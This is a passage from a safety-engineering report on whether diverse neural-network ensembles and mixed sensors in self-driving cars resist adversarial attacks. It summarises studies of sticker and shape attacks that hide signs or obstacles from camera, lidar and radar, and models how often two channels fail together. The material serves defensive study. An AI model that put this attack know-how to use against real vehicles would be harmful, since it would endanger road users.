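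The averaged output became slightly more accurate on unaltered images even though every member became less accurate. Averaging can hide this loss, but the vehicle's one-out-of-two rule uses each network's own answer, so its engineer would need to check again how often both networks are wrong on the same input.

The choice of what to diversify also matters. If one network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit and the other as a give-way sign, their wrong answers are as diverse as ADP could make them, but the vehicle still fails to stop. The disagreement could raise an alarm, and Pang and colleagues used the diversity measure to detect adversarial examples, but an attacker who knew about the alarm could try to make the wrong answers match.

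### Turning the gradients apart

Transfer depends on the angle between two networks' gradients, so training could control that angle directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add a gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log(sum of exp(cos θ) over all pairs of networks)

loss = average ordinary loss + 0.5 × GAL

Here θ is the angle between the input gradients of two networks. For a single pair, GAL is cos θ. For more networks, the exponential gives more weight to the most closely aligned pairs. Kariyappa and Qureshi also added noise to the training images so that the gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

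They trained ensembles of five networks, some with a single architecture and some with a mixture, and gave the attacker the training data and the architectures but not the weights. The attacker trained a separate ensemble of the same make-up and used it to generate adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five attack methods. The last rows include ensemble adversarial training, which trains the networks on adversarial examples made with another, fixed network.

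| Ensemble | Extra training | Unaltered images | ε about 8/255 | ε about 23/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20s | None | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Mixed architectures | None | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Five ResNet-20s | GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Mixed architectures | GAL | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
| Five ResNet-20s | Adversarial | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Five ResNet-20s | Adversarial and GAL | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

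Without extra training, the mixed ensemble was hardly more resistant than five copies of one architecture. All its members were convolutional. The attacker also used the same mixture of architectures, but a well-informed outsider might do the same when attacking a product.

GAL helped considerably at the smaller budget, but adversarial training alone helped more, with a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Combining the two gave the most resistance, so the difference in gradients added some protection beyond adversarial training.

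These were all transferred attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not report a white-box attack on their ensembles, and they left open whether attacks made on a diverse ensemble would transfer better than those made on an ordinary one.

*TRS* also makes the networks smoother, because perpendicular gradients are a poor guide to whether attacks transfer if the gradients change direction sharply near the input. Its loss adds a term averaged over all pairs of networks. One part of the term penalises similar gradients and the other a lack of smoothness, and the designer chooses a weight for each.

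### Separating the features

*DVERGE* (Yang and colleagues, 2020) changes what the networks learn. It trains each network not to rely on the fragile features, described by Ilyas and colleagues, that fool the others.

For the vehicle, DVERGE would start with a photograph of a stop sign and one of a speed-limit sign. It would alter the stop sign slightly until a chosen layer of the convolutional network responded to it much as it does to the speed-limit sign. A person would still see a stop sign. The transformer would then learn to label the altered photograph "stop sign", and the two networks would swap roles. In an ensemble of N networks, each one trains on images altered against the other N − 1:

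loss for network i = sum, over every other network j, of i's loss on images altered to mislead j

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) compares this simplified loss with an earlier form that also included each network's ordinary loss on unaltered images. The simplified form relies on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. The main drawback is the computing time needed to optimise new altered images throughout training.

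In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) first tested whether networks would share fewer attacks if their weights were further apart. They trained pairs of digit classifiers and forced the weights apart by different amounts, but the distance had no effect on transfer. The networks' internal features still differed by little more than a linear transformation.

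They then penalised that similarity. A linear regression predicts one network's features from the other's, and R² is the share of the variation that it explains. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the extra loss is

correlation loss = −log(1 − R²)

In their example, which compresses each network's features to one number, R² fell from 0.991 to 0.605, and the corresponding loss fell from 4.7 to 0.9. The measure also handles a difficulty Gupta and colleagues identified, where one network's features are a scrambled version of another's. Regression undoes any linear scrambling, so R² for such a pair would be 1.

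Decorrelation reduced transfer considerably, though the benefit shrank as the changes to the images grew. The limit on those changes ranged from about 13/255 to 51/255, which is large even for digits. Average accuracy on unaltered digits rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional pair and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for the fully connected pair. Wiedeman and Wang also found that, after the same short period of DVERGE training, decorrelated pairs shared fewer attacks than ordinary pairs.

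Training networks to have uncorrelated features might also help a company that deploys only one network. The company could train an ordinary network, keep it private, and then train the product to have features uncorrelated with that network's. Adversarial examples made on another ordinary network would probably fool the product less often. The protection would weaken if the attacker guessed the method and trained a source model the same way.

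### Attacks made on several source models

An outsider can use several source models. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that attacks made on an ensemble transferred better than those made on a single network, so they gave their attacker five source models. They published no figures for different numbers of sources, but the geometry of gradients gives an idea of the effect.

Suppose all the gradients have the same length, and every two networks, including the target, have gradients with cosine c. An attacker who follows the average gradient of N sources achieves this share of the white-box rise in the target's loss:

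share = c√N / √(1 + (N − 1)c)

| Number of source models | Share of the white-box rise, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 20 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 32% |

Averaging across source models cancels some of what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. Five sources nearly double the effect, but the next fifteen add much less. Real networks will not fit the assumptions exactly, and a larger rise in loss does not translate directly into a transfer rate. Still, a safety argument based on one source model probably understates what an attacker willing to use several can do.

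### Attacks on every member at once

A joint attack may fool two networks even when no attack on one transfers to the other, as in the case of perpendicular gradients. Adding more networks makes a joint attack harder, but only gradually.

Suppose the N models in an ensemble have gradients that are all perpendicular and equally long, the outcome *TRS* aims for. If the attacker moves along the average of these gradients, each model's loss rises 1/√N as much as it would if the attacker took a step of the same size against that model alone.

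| Members to fool together | Rise in each member's loss | Size of change needed to match a separate attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 58% | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 times |

Even if five networks' gradients were exactly perpendicular, the attacker would only need to make a change about twice as large. Angles above 90 degrees would help more, but three or more gradients cannot all point in opposite directions. Three gradients can at best be 120 degrees apart. No small change then raises all three losses, but two-out-of-three voting fails when two networks are wrong, and the attacker can still raise any two losses by half as much each as a change of the same size could raise one alone.

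*Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticises GAL for ignoring the best possible arrangement of gradient directions and the lengths of the gradients. If one member of an averaging ensemble has a much steeper loss than the rest, an attacker may be able to defeat the ensemble mainly through that member.

The case for ADP is that if attacks transfer poorly between an ensemble's members, an outsider's attack should also transfer poorly to the ensemble. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent evaluation, selected ADP for testing on this reasoning and used a synthetic model to stand in for the defence. But attacks can transfer poorly between members and still transfer well from a synthetic model to the ensemble. A synthetic model that learns the whole task may pick up features from several members, just as a model that sees the full image can be a source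 of attacks on models that each see only half.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and a different group of colleagues designed attacks specifically for thirteen published defences, including ADP, and circumvented all of them. The accuracy that Pang and colleagues had measured under their own white-box attacks was therefore not a reliable estimate of the ensemble's robustness.

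The same evaluation shows why a failed joint attack is weak evidence of safety. After evaluating another defence that combined several networks, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers can easily make mistakes when treating the networks as one target, but that a simple method often works once someone finds it. They also found that several small improvements to an attack, each lowering accuracy by a few percentage points, can bring an already low accuracy close to zero.

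Wiedeman and Wang's joint attack probably contains such a mistake. They built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, with two decorrelated paths through its most compressed part. A classifier labelled both reconstructions, and they counted the system as correct if either label was right (one-out-of-two voting). Under joint attack, the system stayed more accurate than an ordinary autoencoder, although its accuracy still fell as the budget grew.

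Their attack maximised the sum of the two paths' squared losses. They squared the losses to stop the attack from concentrating on one path, but maximising a sum of squares has the opposite effect. Suppose the losses are 1 and 3, and the attacker can raise either by 1. Raising the smaller loss brings the sum of squares to 13, while raising the larger brings it to 17. The attack therefore favours the path it has already damaged more, though it needs to defeat both. Maximising the smaller of the two losses would be a better test, and might find more joint failures.

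The two paths also shared layers at the start and end. When Wiedeman and Wang increased the number of separate layers in the digit system from two to all six, at least one path was more likely to answer correctly. They attribute the improvement to removing shared layers, where a disturbance can spread to both paths. Two channels that use the same pretrained layers could have the same problem.

Recent ensemble defences rarely rely on diversity alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes methods that add adversarial training against a range of publicly available models, and others that save time by training on faster but weaker attacks while encouraging the networks' internal representations to differ. Training on weaker attacks may leave the networks vulnerable to the same attacks. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, many attacks fooled more than one of the networks that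 had only light adversarial training.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles using one of four diversity methods, which include ADP, GAL and DVERGE. With ResNet-18 networks, the four versions scored within two points of one another on every measure, so the choice of method seems to have mattered little there.

### Ordinary errors as a guide to attacks

Networks that share few errors on ordinary images may still share many attacks. The correlation or overlap between their errors depends on how many of the images that a vehicle meets fool both networks. An attacker needs only one such image close to that of the target sign, even if it would never occur in ordinary driving. Two networks could each misread 1% of ordinary signs, with no sign in common, and yet for every sign there could be a small change that fools both.

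The experiments suggest that different factors affect ordinary errors and adversarial transfer. For the small networks trained on letters and CIFAR-10, separate training data reduced the correlation of ordinary errors, but a different architecture did not. For the deepfake detectors in the previous section, a shared backbone raised transfer under AutoAttack much more than shared training data did. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the sizes of the differences were not the same. Still, an engineer who used ordinary errors to choose between these kinds of diversity could easily choose the wrong one for limiting transfer.

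Pang and colleagues' results show the same gap within one experiment. The ordinary and ADP ensembles differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on unaltered images, but by nearly 24 under their white-box attack at the larger budget. Neither figure predicted how ADP would perform against the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it.

Resistance to attack is also a poor guide to accuracy on unaltered images. Against transferred attacks with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, GAL raised the accuracy of five ResNet-20s from 8.6% to 50.0%, but it lowered their accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

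## Physical attacks, mixed sensors and commercial products

The members of an ensemble usually receive the same image, so an attacker who alters that image can affect all of them. Vehicle designers can avoid this by adding a sensor that works differently. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure the distance to nearby surfaces and produces a 3D point cloud, while radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. A coloured sticker that causes errors in a camera-based system barely changes lidar measurements.

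The IEC checklist gives sensors the most diversity points for measuring by different physical principles, and that weighting seems justified for sticker attacks. Attacks are also harder outside the laboratory, because a real object has to mislead the vehicle as distances and angles change.

### One object, two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, chose to alter the shape of objects because a camera and a lidar both respond to shape. A dent changes both the camera's image and the points the lidar records. They made small changes to the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and optimised each shape so that neither sensor's network would detect the object. This is a joint attack, since it targets both channels from the start.

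The networks came from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both systems run a separate network for each sensor and combine the detected objects by fixed rules, so each sensor is a channel in the usual safety sense. Cao and colleagues paired two lidar networks with two camera networks, which gave four combinations. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so even one-out-of-two voting would have failed.

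| Test | Sensors | Altered object | Ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rendered into 100 recorded road scenes | Lidar and camera | Both missed it in 91–100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
| Full-size printed cube, scanned from a real vehicle | Lidar only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| Printed cone at 1:6.67 scale on a model road | Lidar and camera | Both missed it at 18 of 20 positions | Both missed it at 1 of 20 positions |
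| Apollo in a driving simulator, 100 runs | Lidar and camera, simulated | 100 collisions | No collisions |

Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both sensors in only 8% of the rendered scenes. Random noise similarly had little effect in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments.

Cao and colleagues did not show a real object going undetected by both sensors while a vehicle could still stop in time. They had access to a real vehicle only early in the project, so their full-size test covers only an older lidar network and a cube. Their miniature test used both sensors, but its distances correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, and they put the braking distance at 25 mph at 7 metres. The collisions all happened in a simulator, so a road hazard is plausible but not established.

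Cao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of both networks and had camera and lidar recordings from the road where the attack would take place. They suggested that an attacker could buy or rent the same vehicle and reverse-engineer its software, or choose a vehicle that runs open-source software.

Some of the attacks transferred. Toy cars made for one combination of networks fooled the others about 75% of the time on average. However, four of the six pairs of combinations share a lidar or camera network, so this figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar system.

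When two sensors work on different physical principles, many attacks on one do not affect the other. Both must observe the same object, however, so its shape is a coupling factor that a designer cannot remove.

A second kind of sensor also helps less with signs than with obstacles. Lidar captures colour and other surface detail poorly, so it is better at confirming that something is in the road than at confirming what a sign says.

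### Fusion that depends on the camera

Many newer systems combine the camera's data with the lidar's or radar's inside one neural network, which produces a single output. The two sensors in such a system may not count as two channels, because neither performs the whole safety function by itself.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked the camera but left the lidar data intact in five models that combine data from both. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones, dropped from 0.824 to 0.353.

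Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five models that combine a camera with radar. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. To disturb the camera, they applied blur and lens distortion to recorded images. Nobody optimised these disturbances against a network, so they are closer to ordinary failures than to adversarial examples, but they do test whether the radar can take over.

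| Disturbance | Loss of detection score | Increase in average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: mildest vertical motion blur | 14–20% | 37–251% |
| Camera: strongest vertical motion blur | 25% | 116–412% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 2–4% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4–8% | 13–21% |

The camera kept working when the radar failed, but the radar did not prevent large losses in performance when the camera failed. Zhou and colleagues report that even the mildest motion blur raised distance errors by 251%, but that figure is for the worst of the three distance models, and errors in the other two rose by 37% to 104%.

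The drop in detection score probably understates the problem, because Zhou and colleagues blurred images from only the front camera, one of six in the dataset. Under most kinds of blur, both detection models' scores fell to about three quarters of their original values and then hardly changed as the blur increased. The models may therefore have stopped detecting most objects in front of the vehicle while still detecting those captured by the other five cameras.

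The design of these models helps to explain why the radar could not take over. They commonly use the camera to propose where objects might be, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the model may discard the radar's evidence of it. This filtering protects against false radar readings, but it resembles two-out-of-two voting, in which both sensors must detect an object. An engineer who assumed one-out-of-two voting because there are two sensors would badly overestimate the redundancy.

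A second sensor can still make an attack harder. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a study in which attacking the camera and lidar together worked better than attacking either one. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking whether the sensors agree, and switching to the other sensor when one degrades. These measures would make the sensors more like separate channels, though a joint attack could defeat both.

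### Three sensors and earlier frames

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a possible defence, but warned that changes in an object's shape might affect radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, later designed one type of object to mislead camera, lidar and radar at once. On a real test vehicle, two small objects were enough to hide another vehicle from the perception system. The attacker again had full knowledge of the system.

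Zhu and colleagues also let the attacker choose the road, the weather and the vehicle to hide. An attacker needs only one favourable scene, whereas a β-factor is an average over all the conditions a system meets. Their experiment therefore shows that a third kind of sensor does not rule out a joint attack, but it does not measure how often such an attack would succeed in an arbitrary place. They propose a way to estimate how much a fusion system relies on each sensor, which could reveal when a three-sensor system depends almost entirely on one.

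Some detectors also combine the current frame with earlier ones, so an object missed in the current frame might still be detected from the earlier ones. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tested this on three detectors, two that use cameras and lidar and one that uses only cameras. They digitally inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded drives and calculated how it would have appeared to the sensors in both the current and earlier frames. The cone stays in the same place as the vehicle approaches, so it can affect the earlier frames too.

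Cui and colleagues report that the attack effectively suppressed detection of the cone in all three detectors. For the camera-only detector, it worked better when they accounted for the influence of earlier frames while optimising the cone's appearance. They optimised the cone separately for each detector, with full knowledge of that detector, so the result concerns white-box attacks and not transfer. The result still suggests that earlier frames add less independent evidence than their number implies.

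There is still little research on mixed sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few covered sensor fusion and that testing in real conditions was limited. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create objects that were not there. This is another possible joint attack, but a digital simulation cannot show whether anyone could carry it out on a moving vehicle.

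### Published attacks on production cars

Most attacks on mixed sensors assume an attacker who knows the system. Carmakers keep the networks in their production cars secret, so an outsider has to rely on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks would transfer to four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

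Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP₂, SIB and FTE. Each uses stickers to stop a network from detecting a sign. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones or better on the original source models, so poor copies are unlikely to explain later failures.

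The researchers generated each attack against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Then they drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the 25 mph sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | No such function |
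| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | No such function | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | No such function | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 failed on every run. The other two, both against the stop sign on car C2, succeeded on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models.

Those earlier rates also ranked the attacks incorrectly. RP₂ had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time, but one version of it fooled C2 on all three runs. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars. A safety argument based on the research-model rates would have overestimated the risk for most of these cars and underestimated it for one.

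This is the best evidence here that laboratory transfer often fails on real products, but we can infer little from it about what a better attack could do. Three failures are also weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that worked on 63% of approaches, independently each time, would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they counted all the sales of five brands but had tested only one model from each of four. It holds only if each brand uses much the same system in all its models and the untested brand's systems behave like the others.

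The study also measured what the driver saw on the display, not whether the car braked. It did not test diverse channels. Nobody outside the companies knows how many networks each car runs. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that sign recognition uses anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 brands that offer it.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that a design feature they call spatial memorisation may be one major reason for the failures. Once a car with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test for this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, while C1 never did.

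Memory gives a car several chances to detect a sign, and one success is enough. It works like one-out-of-two voting extended to n moments during the approach. Suppose an attack that hides a sign succeeds at each moment with probability h, an attack that creates a false sign succeeds with probability a, and the moments are independent. Then

probability that the sign stays hidden = hⁿ

probability that the car remembers a false sign = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

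If each attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, the real sign stays hidden throughout 3% of the time, but the car stores a false sign 97% of the time.

Successive moments are not independent in practice, but an attack's success varies with distance. When Wang and colleagues tested FTE on the network it was made for, it hid the sign 88.9% of the time within 5 metres but only 3.1% of the time at 15 to 20 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections could detect the sign at the longer distance and ignore the later misses. Machida's input diversity uses different views in much the same way, but a moving car gets them without a second camera.

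Wang and colleagues photographed altered stop signs outdoors and estimated how often each attack would hide the sign throughout a vehicle's approach. They tested the transferred attacks on six research models.

| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, car with memory | Transferred, average over distances | Transferred, car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
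| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Counting memory cut the success rate of the transferred attacks to about a third. Memory is therefore a credible explanation for some of the attacks' failures on the cars, but the results on the cars do not identify it as the cause. The attacks fooled only one car, which has memory. C1, the only car without memory, resisted all six attacks, so its resistance must come from something else, perhaps a network that has little in common with the two source models.

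The feature also has a drawback. A second version of SIB makes a network detect a sign that is not there. In the calculation for cars with memory, the transferred version created a false stop sign 64.2% of the time, while the version that hides a sign succeeded 12.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the production cars. For a vehicle that brakes automatically, memory would make a missed stop sign less likely but a sudden stop on an open road more likely. An engineer makes the same trade-off by choosing one-out-of-two over two-out-of-two voting.

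### Earlier tests on products

The attacks failed on these four cars, but two papers report successful attacks on commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, and claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. The attack did not require access to the car's model. The original FTE paper also reported success against one unnamed commercial vehicle.

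Results like these can show that a particular product was vulnerable when tested. They do not show how often other products are vulnerable, as FTE's failure on all four of the later cars illustrates. They may not even apply to the same product after a software update.

Commercial image-recognition services are easier to test than cars because a researcher can send them thousands of images remotely. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, though they had trained those classifiers themselves on the companies' platforms. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) studied transfer attacks on a large scale in real computer-vision settings. Such tests are useful for comparing many attacks on a closed system, but they do not show whether a change to an image would survive printing, daylight and a moving camera. A provider can also replace the model behind its service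 at any time, so results from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest.

### The accident record

None of the studies discussed here attributes a recorded road accident to a transferred adversarial example. However, they are experiments and research reviews, not searches of accident records, so they do not rule out that such an accident has occurred.

Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, between July 2021 and May 2024. The total does not separate crashes by cause, so it is not evidence of attacks. An attack would also be hard to recognise in such records. If a network missed a stop sign because of a sticker, the crash could look much like one caused by glare, unless investigators recovered the sign or the camera images and tested them on the vehicle's own network. To attribute the failure to transfer, they would also have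 to know that the attacker had designed the sticker using a different model.

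## How much diversity credit survives an attacker

Engineers cannot yet tell from accident records how often an attack defeats two channels at once, so they have to estimate it from a model of joint failure. Software researchers built such models for ordinary failures in the 1980s. The models explain why diversity helps less than it would if the channels failed independently, and it is easy to see which of their assumptions an attacker breaks.

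### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would get x wrong. If a customer picks two of the programs at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in normal use gives

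P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, the p of earlier sections. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance is never negative, so the probability that two programs fail together is, on average, at least p². They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

For the vehicle, the population would be all the networks that competent teams might train to detect stop signs. Suppose 99% of signs are so clear that no network misses them, and 1% are half covered in snow, with each network having a 10% chance of missing any one of those. A single network then misses 1 sign in 1,000. Two networks both miss a snowy sign 1% of the time, or 100 joint misses in a million signs, compared with 1 in a million if they failed independently. This can happen even if the teams share no code or data, because the same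 signs are hard for every network.

A β-factor of 10% would give the same 100 joint misses. But if there were twice as many snowy signs, each half as likely to be missed, p would stay at 1 in 1,000 and β would fall to 5%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together, because the probability of failure varies with the input, and the same doubt applies to β.

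With three versions and a majority vote, the probability of failure on an input x is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, where θ is the fraction of the population that gets x wrong. If 10% get it wrong, the vote fails with probability 2.8%, so voting helps. If 60% get it wrong, the vote fails with probability 64.8%, which is worse than the 60% for a single version. Such inputs should be rare in normal use, but an attacker looks for them.

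The formulas average over every set of versions the customer might have drawn, so the pair in a particular vehicle may do better or worse than the average.

### Versions built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a convolutional network misses sign x, and θ_B(x) the chance that a transformer does. Then

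P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if signs that are hard for one kind of network tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, two versions built by different methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which on average is impossible for two versions built by the same method.

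Filipiuk and Singh found that transformers coped better with heavy blur and convolutional networks with low contrast. As an extreme case, suppose convolutional networks miss 10% of blurred signs and nothing else, transformers miss 10% of low-contrast signs and nothing else, and each kind of sign makes up 1% of the total. Each network still misses 1 sign in 1,000, but the two never miss the same one. Real networks' misses will overlap more. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance will probably not be negative in practice, but Eckhardt and Lee's result is still the worst case.

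Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish three ways to pursue diversity. Separation means keeping the development teams apart in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Forced diversity means making the teams work differently, for instance by requiring one of them to build a transformer. Tailored diversity means using knowledge of the channels' weaknesses to choose a second channel that is strong where the first is weak. Pairing two networks because one handles blur and the other low contrast would be tailored diversity, at least for images degraded by weather rather than by an attacker.

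### What changes when someone chooses the input

Both formulas average over the signs that vehicles normally meet. An attacker chooses a single sign, x, so the probability of joint failure becomes θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). If 90% of convolutional networks and 80% of transformers would miss that sign, a randomly chosen pair with one of each has a 72% chance of both missing it, even if such pairs rarely fail together on ordinary roads.

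Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independent failures is that θ, the probability that a randomly chosen network fails on a given input, is the same for all inputs except those with zero probability in normal use. For practical purposes, a stop sign carrying one exact pattern of tiny changes is such an exception. Every network in the population could miss it without affecting the calculated rate of joint failure. Errors on ordinary roads are therefore a poor guide to errors under attack, even if their covariance is negative.

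An attacker who has copies of both networks needs only one image that both miss. Each network either detects a given image or misses it, so the attacker doesn't need to consider a population of images.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the many security specialists who object to putting probabilities on deliberate acts confuse how a failure happens with when it happens. A software bug is deterministic, since the same conditions trigger it every time, but nobody knows when those conditions will next arise. Similarly, attackers know what they are doing, but the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will come. The owner's probability is therefore a degree of belief. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the evidence for it varies greatly, from vandalism by large crowds, which people can count and extrapolate, to a one-off attack by a hostile government, which is almost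 impossible to extrapolate.

They defend rough numbers mainly as a way to compare designs and to lay out an expert's assumptions for others to criticise. In their main example, a company wants to run two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. They advise against judging the pair by its average performance. The company should divide attacks into types and calculate

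P(both fail) = sum over types of P(type) × P(both fail, given that type)

Two types are enough for a first calculation about the vehicle: ordinary signs and signs that someone has altered.

### The stop-sign calculation

Let a be the probability that an attacker has altered the next stop sign, and τ the transfer rate (in the hardware formula of the first section, τ was the time between tests). Suppose the attacker makes the change on a copy of the vehicle's convolutional network and nearly always fools that network. Both networks then miss the sign with probability

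P(both miss) ≈ (1 − a)βp + aτ

As before, each network misses 1 ordinary sign in 1,000. Let β be 2%, the value that the IEC's worked case gives a diverse system. This is generous, because nothing in the checklist supports it for two neural networks. Let a be 1 in 10,000, so an attacker has altered 100 of every million signs.

| System | Ordinary misses per million signs | Misses caused by attacks | Total |
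|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Two networks, τ = 2.8% | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Two networks, τ = 14.3% | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Two networks, τ = 71.9% | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| Two networks, τ = 100% | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The first three transfer rates are the averages that Hanrui Wang and colleagues measured from a ResNet-50 to three other architectures, using a plain attack and then OPS at 4/255, and OPS at 16/255. All three rates come from digital photographs, so they only illustrate what might happen at the roadside.

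Adding the second network reduces ordinary misses by a factor of 50. It reduces misses caused by attacks by a factor of about 7 if τ is 14.3%, and by a factor of only 1.4 if τ is 71.9%. An engineer who applied the factor of 50 to all misses would predict 22 joint misses in a million, but the total would be 34 at the lower value of τ and 92 at the higher.

From the same figures, β for all failures together (joint misses divided by the misses of a single network) is 3.1% at the lower transfer rate and 8.4% at the higher. The second value exceeds 5%, the maximum in the IEC's table for logic, although only 1 sign in 10,000 has been altered.

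Diversity also makes attacks a larger part of the remaining risk. The fewer ordinary signs a pair of networks misses, the fewer attacks it takes to cause most of the remaining misses. With one network, attacks cause as many misses as ordinary failures do when an attacker has altered about 1 sign in 1,000. With two networks, this happens at about 1 in 7,000 if τ is 14.3%, and at about 1 in 36,000 if τ is 71.9%.

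### Neither a nor τ is a fixed property

The least reliable number in the calculation is a, because attacks have no steady rate. Once someone publishes a pattern that works, others may copy it onto many signs. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in computer security, where intruders may exploit a newly discovered vulnerability intensively until someone fixes it. Even accurate past records of a could therefore fail to predict its value the following week.

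Failures under attack also come in clusters. Suppose 5,000 cars of one model pass an altered sign in a day. They all run the same two networks, so apart from differences in light and distance, they will all detect the sign or all miss it. With τ at 14.3%, most likely none of them runs the sign, but about one time in seven nearly all of them do. The long-run average is the same as if each car failed independently, but a safety argument based only on the average leaves out the possibility of thousands of failures at one junction.

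The transfer rate also depends on the attacker's resources. An attacker who buys the same car can test several altered signs and put up only one that works. If each attempt independently has a 14.3% chance of fooling the second network, at least one of ten will succeed 79% of the time. Attempts on the same sign will not be fully independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

If the attacker has copies of both networks and attacks them jointly, τ in the formula becomes the success rate of the joint attack, which may be close to 1. In Cao and colleagues' rendered road scenes, joint attacks on camera and lidar succeeded at least 91% of the time. The rate for the vehicle's own pair of networks could differ, but it can be high even if attacks rarely transfer between them.

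Some published figures can be mistaken for values of τ. Mamede and colleagues' best-source rate of 64.48% is for a single target, so the joint rate for a fixed pair of detectors could be anywhere from zero to 64.48%.

The range is narrower when a single altered image goes to both targets. OPS on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled ViT-B on 325 of Wang and colleagues' 500 photographs and Swin-B on 336. Between 161 and 325 photographs must therefore have fooled both, so the joint rate for a vehicle with those two transformers would be between 32.2% and 65.0%. The researchers could find the exact figure by counting the photographs that fooled both, and anyone who measures transfer for a safety argument should report that count.

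### How voting changes the answer

So far the vehicle has used one-out-of-two voting, and the attacker has wanted to hide a sign. An attacker who instead wants to make the vehicle brake on an open road has to fool only one network, so transfer makes no difference.

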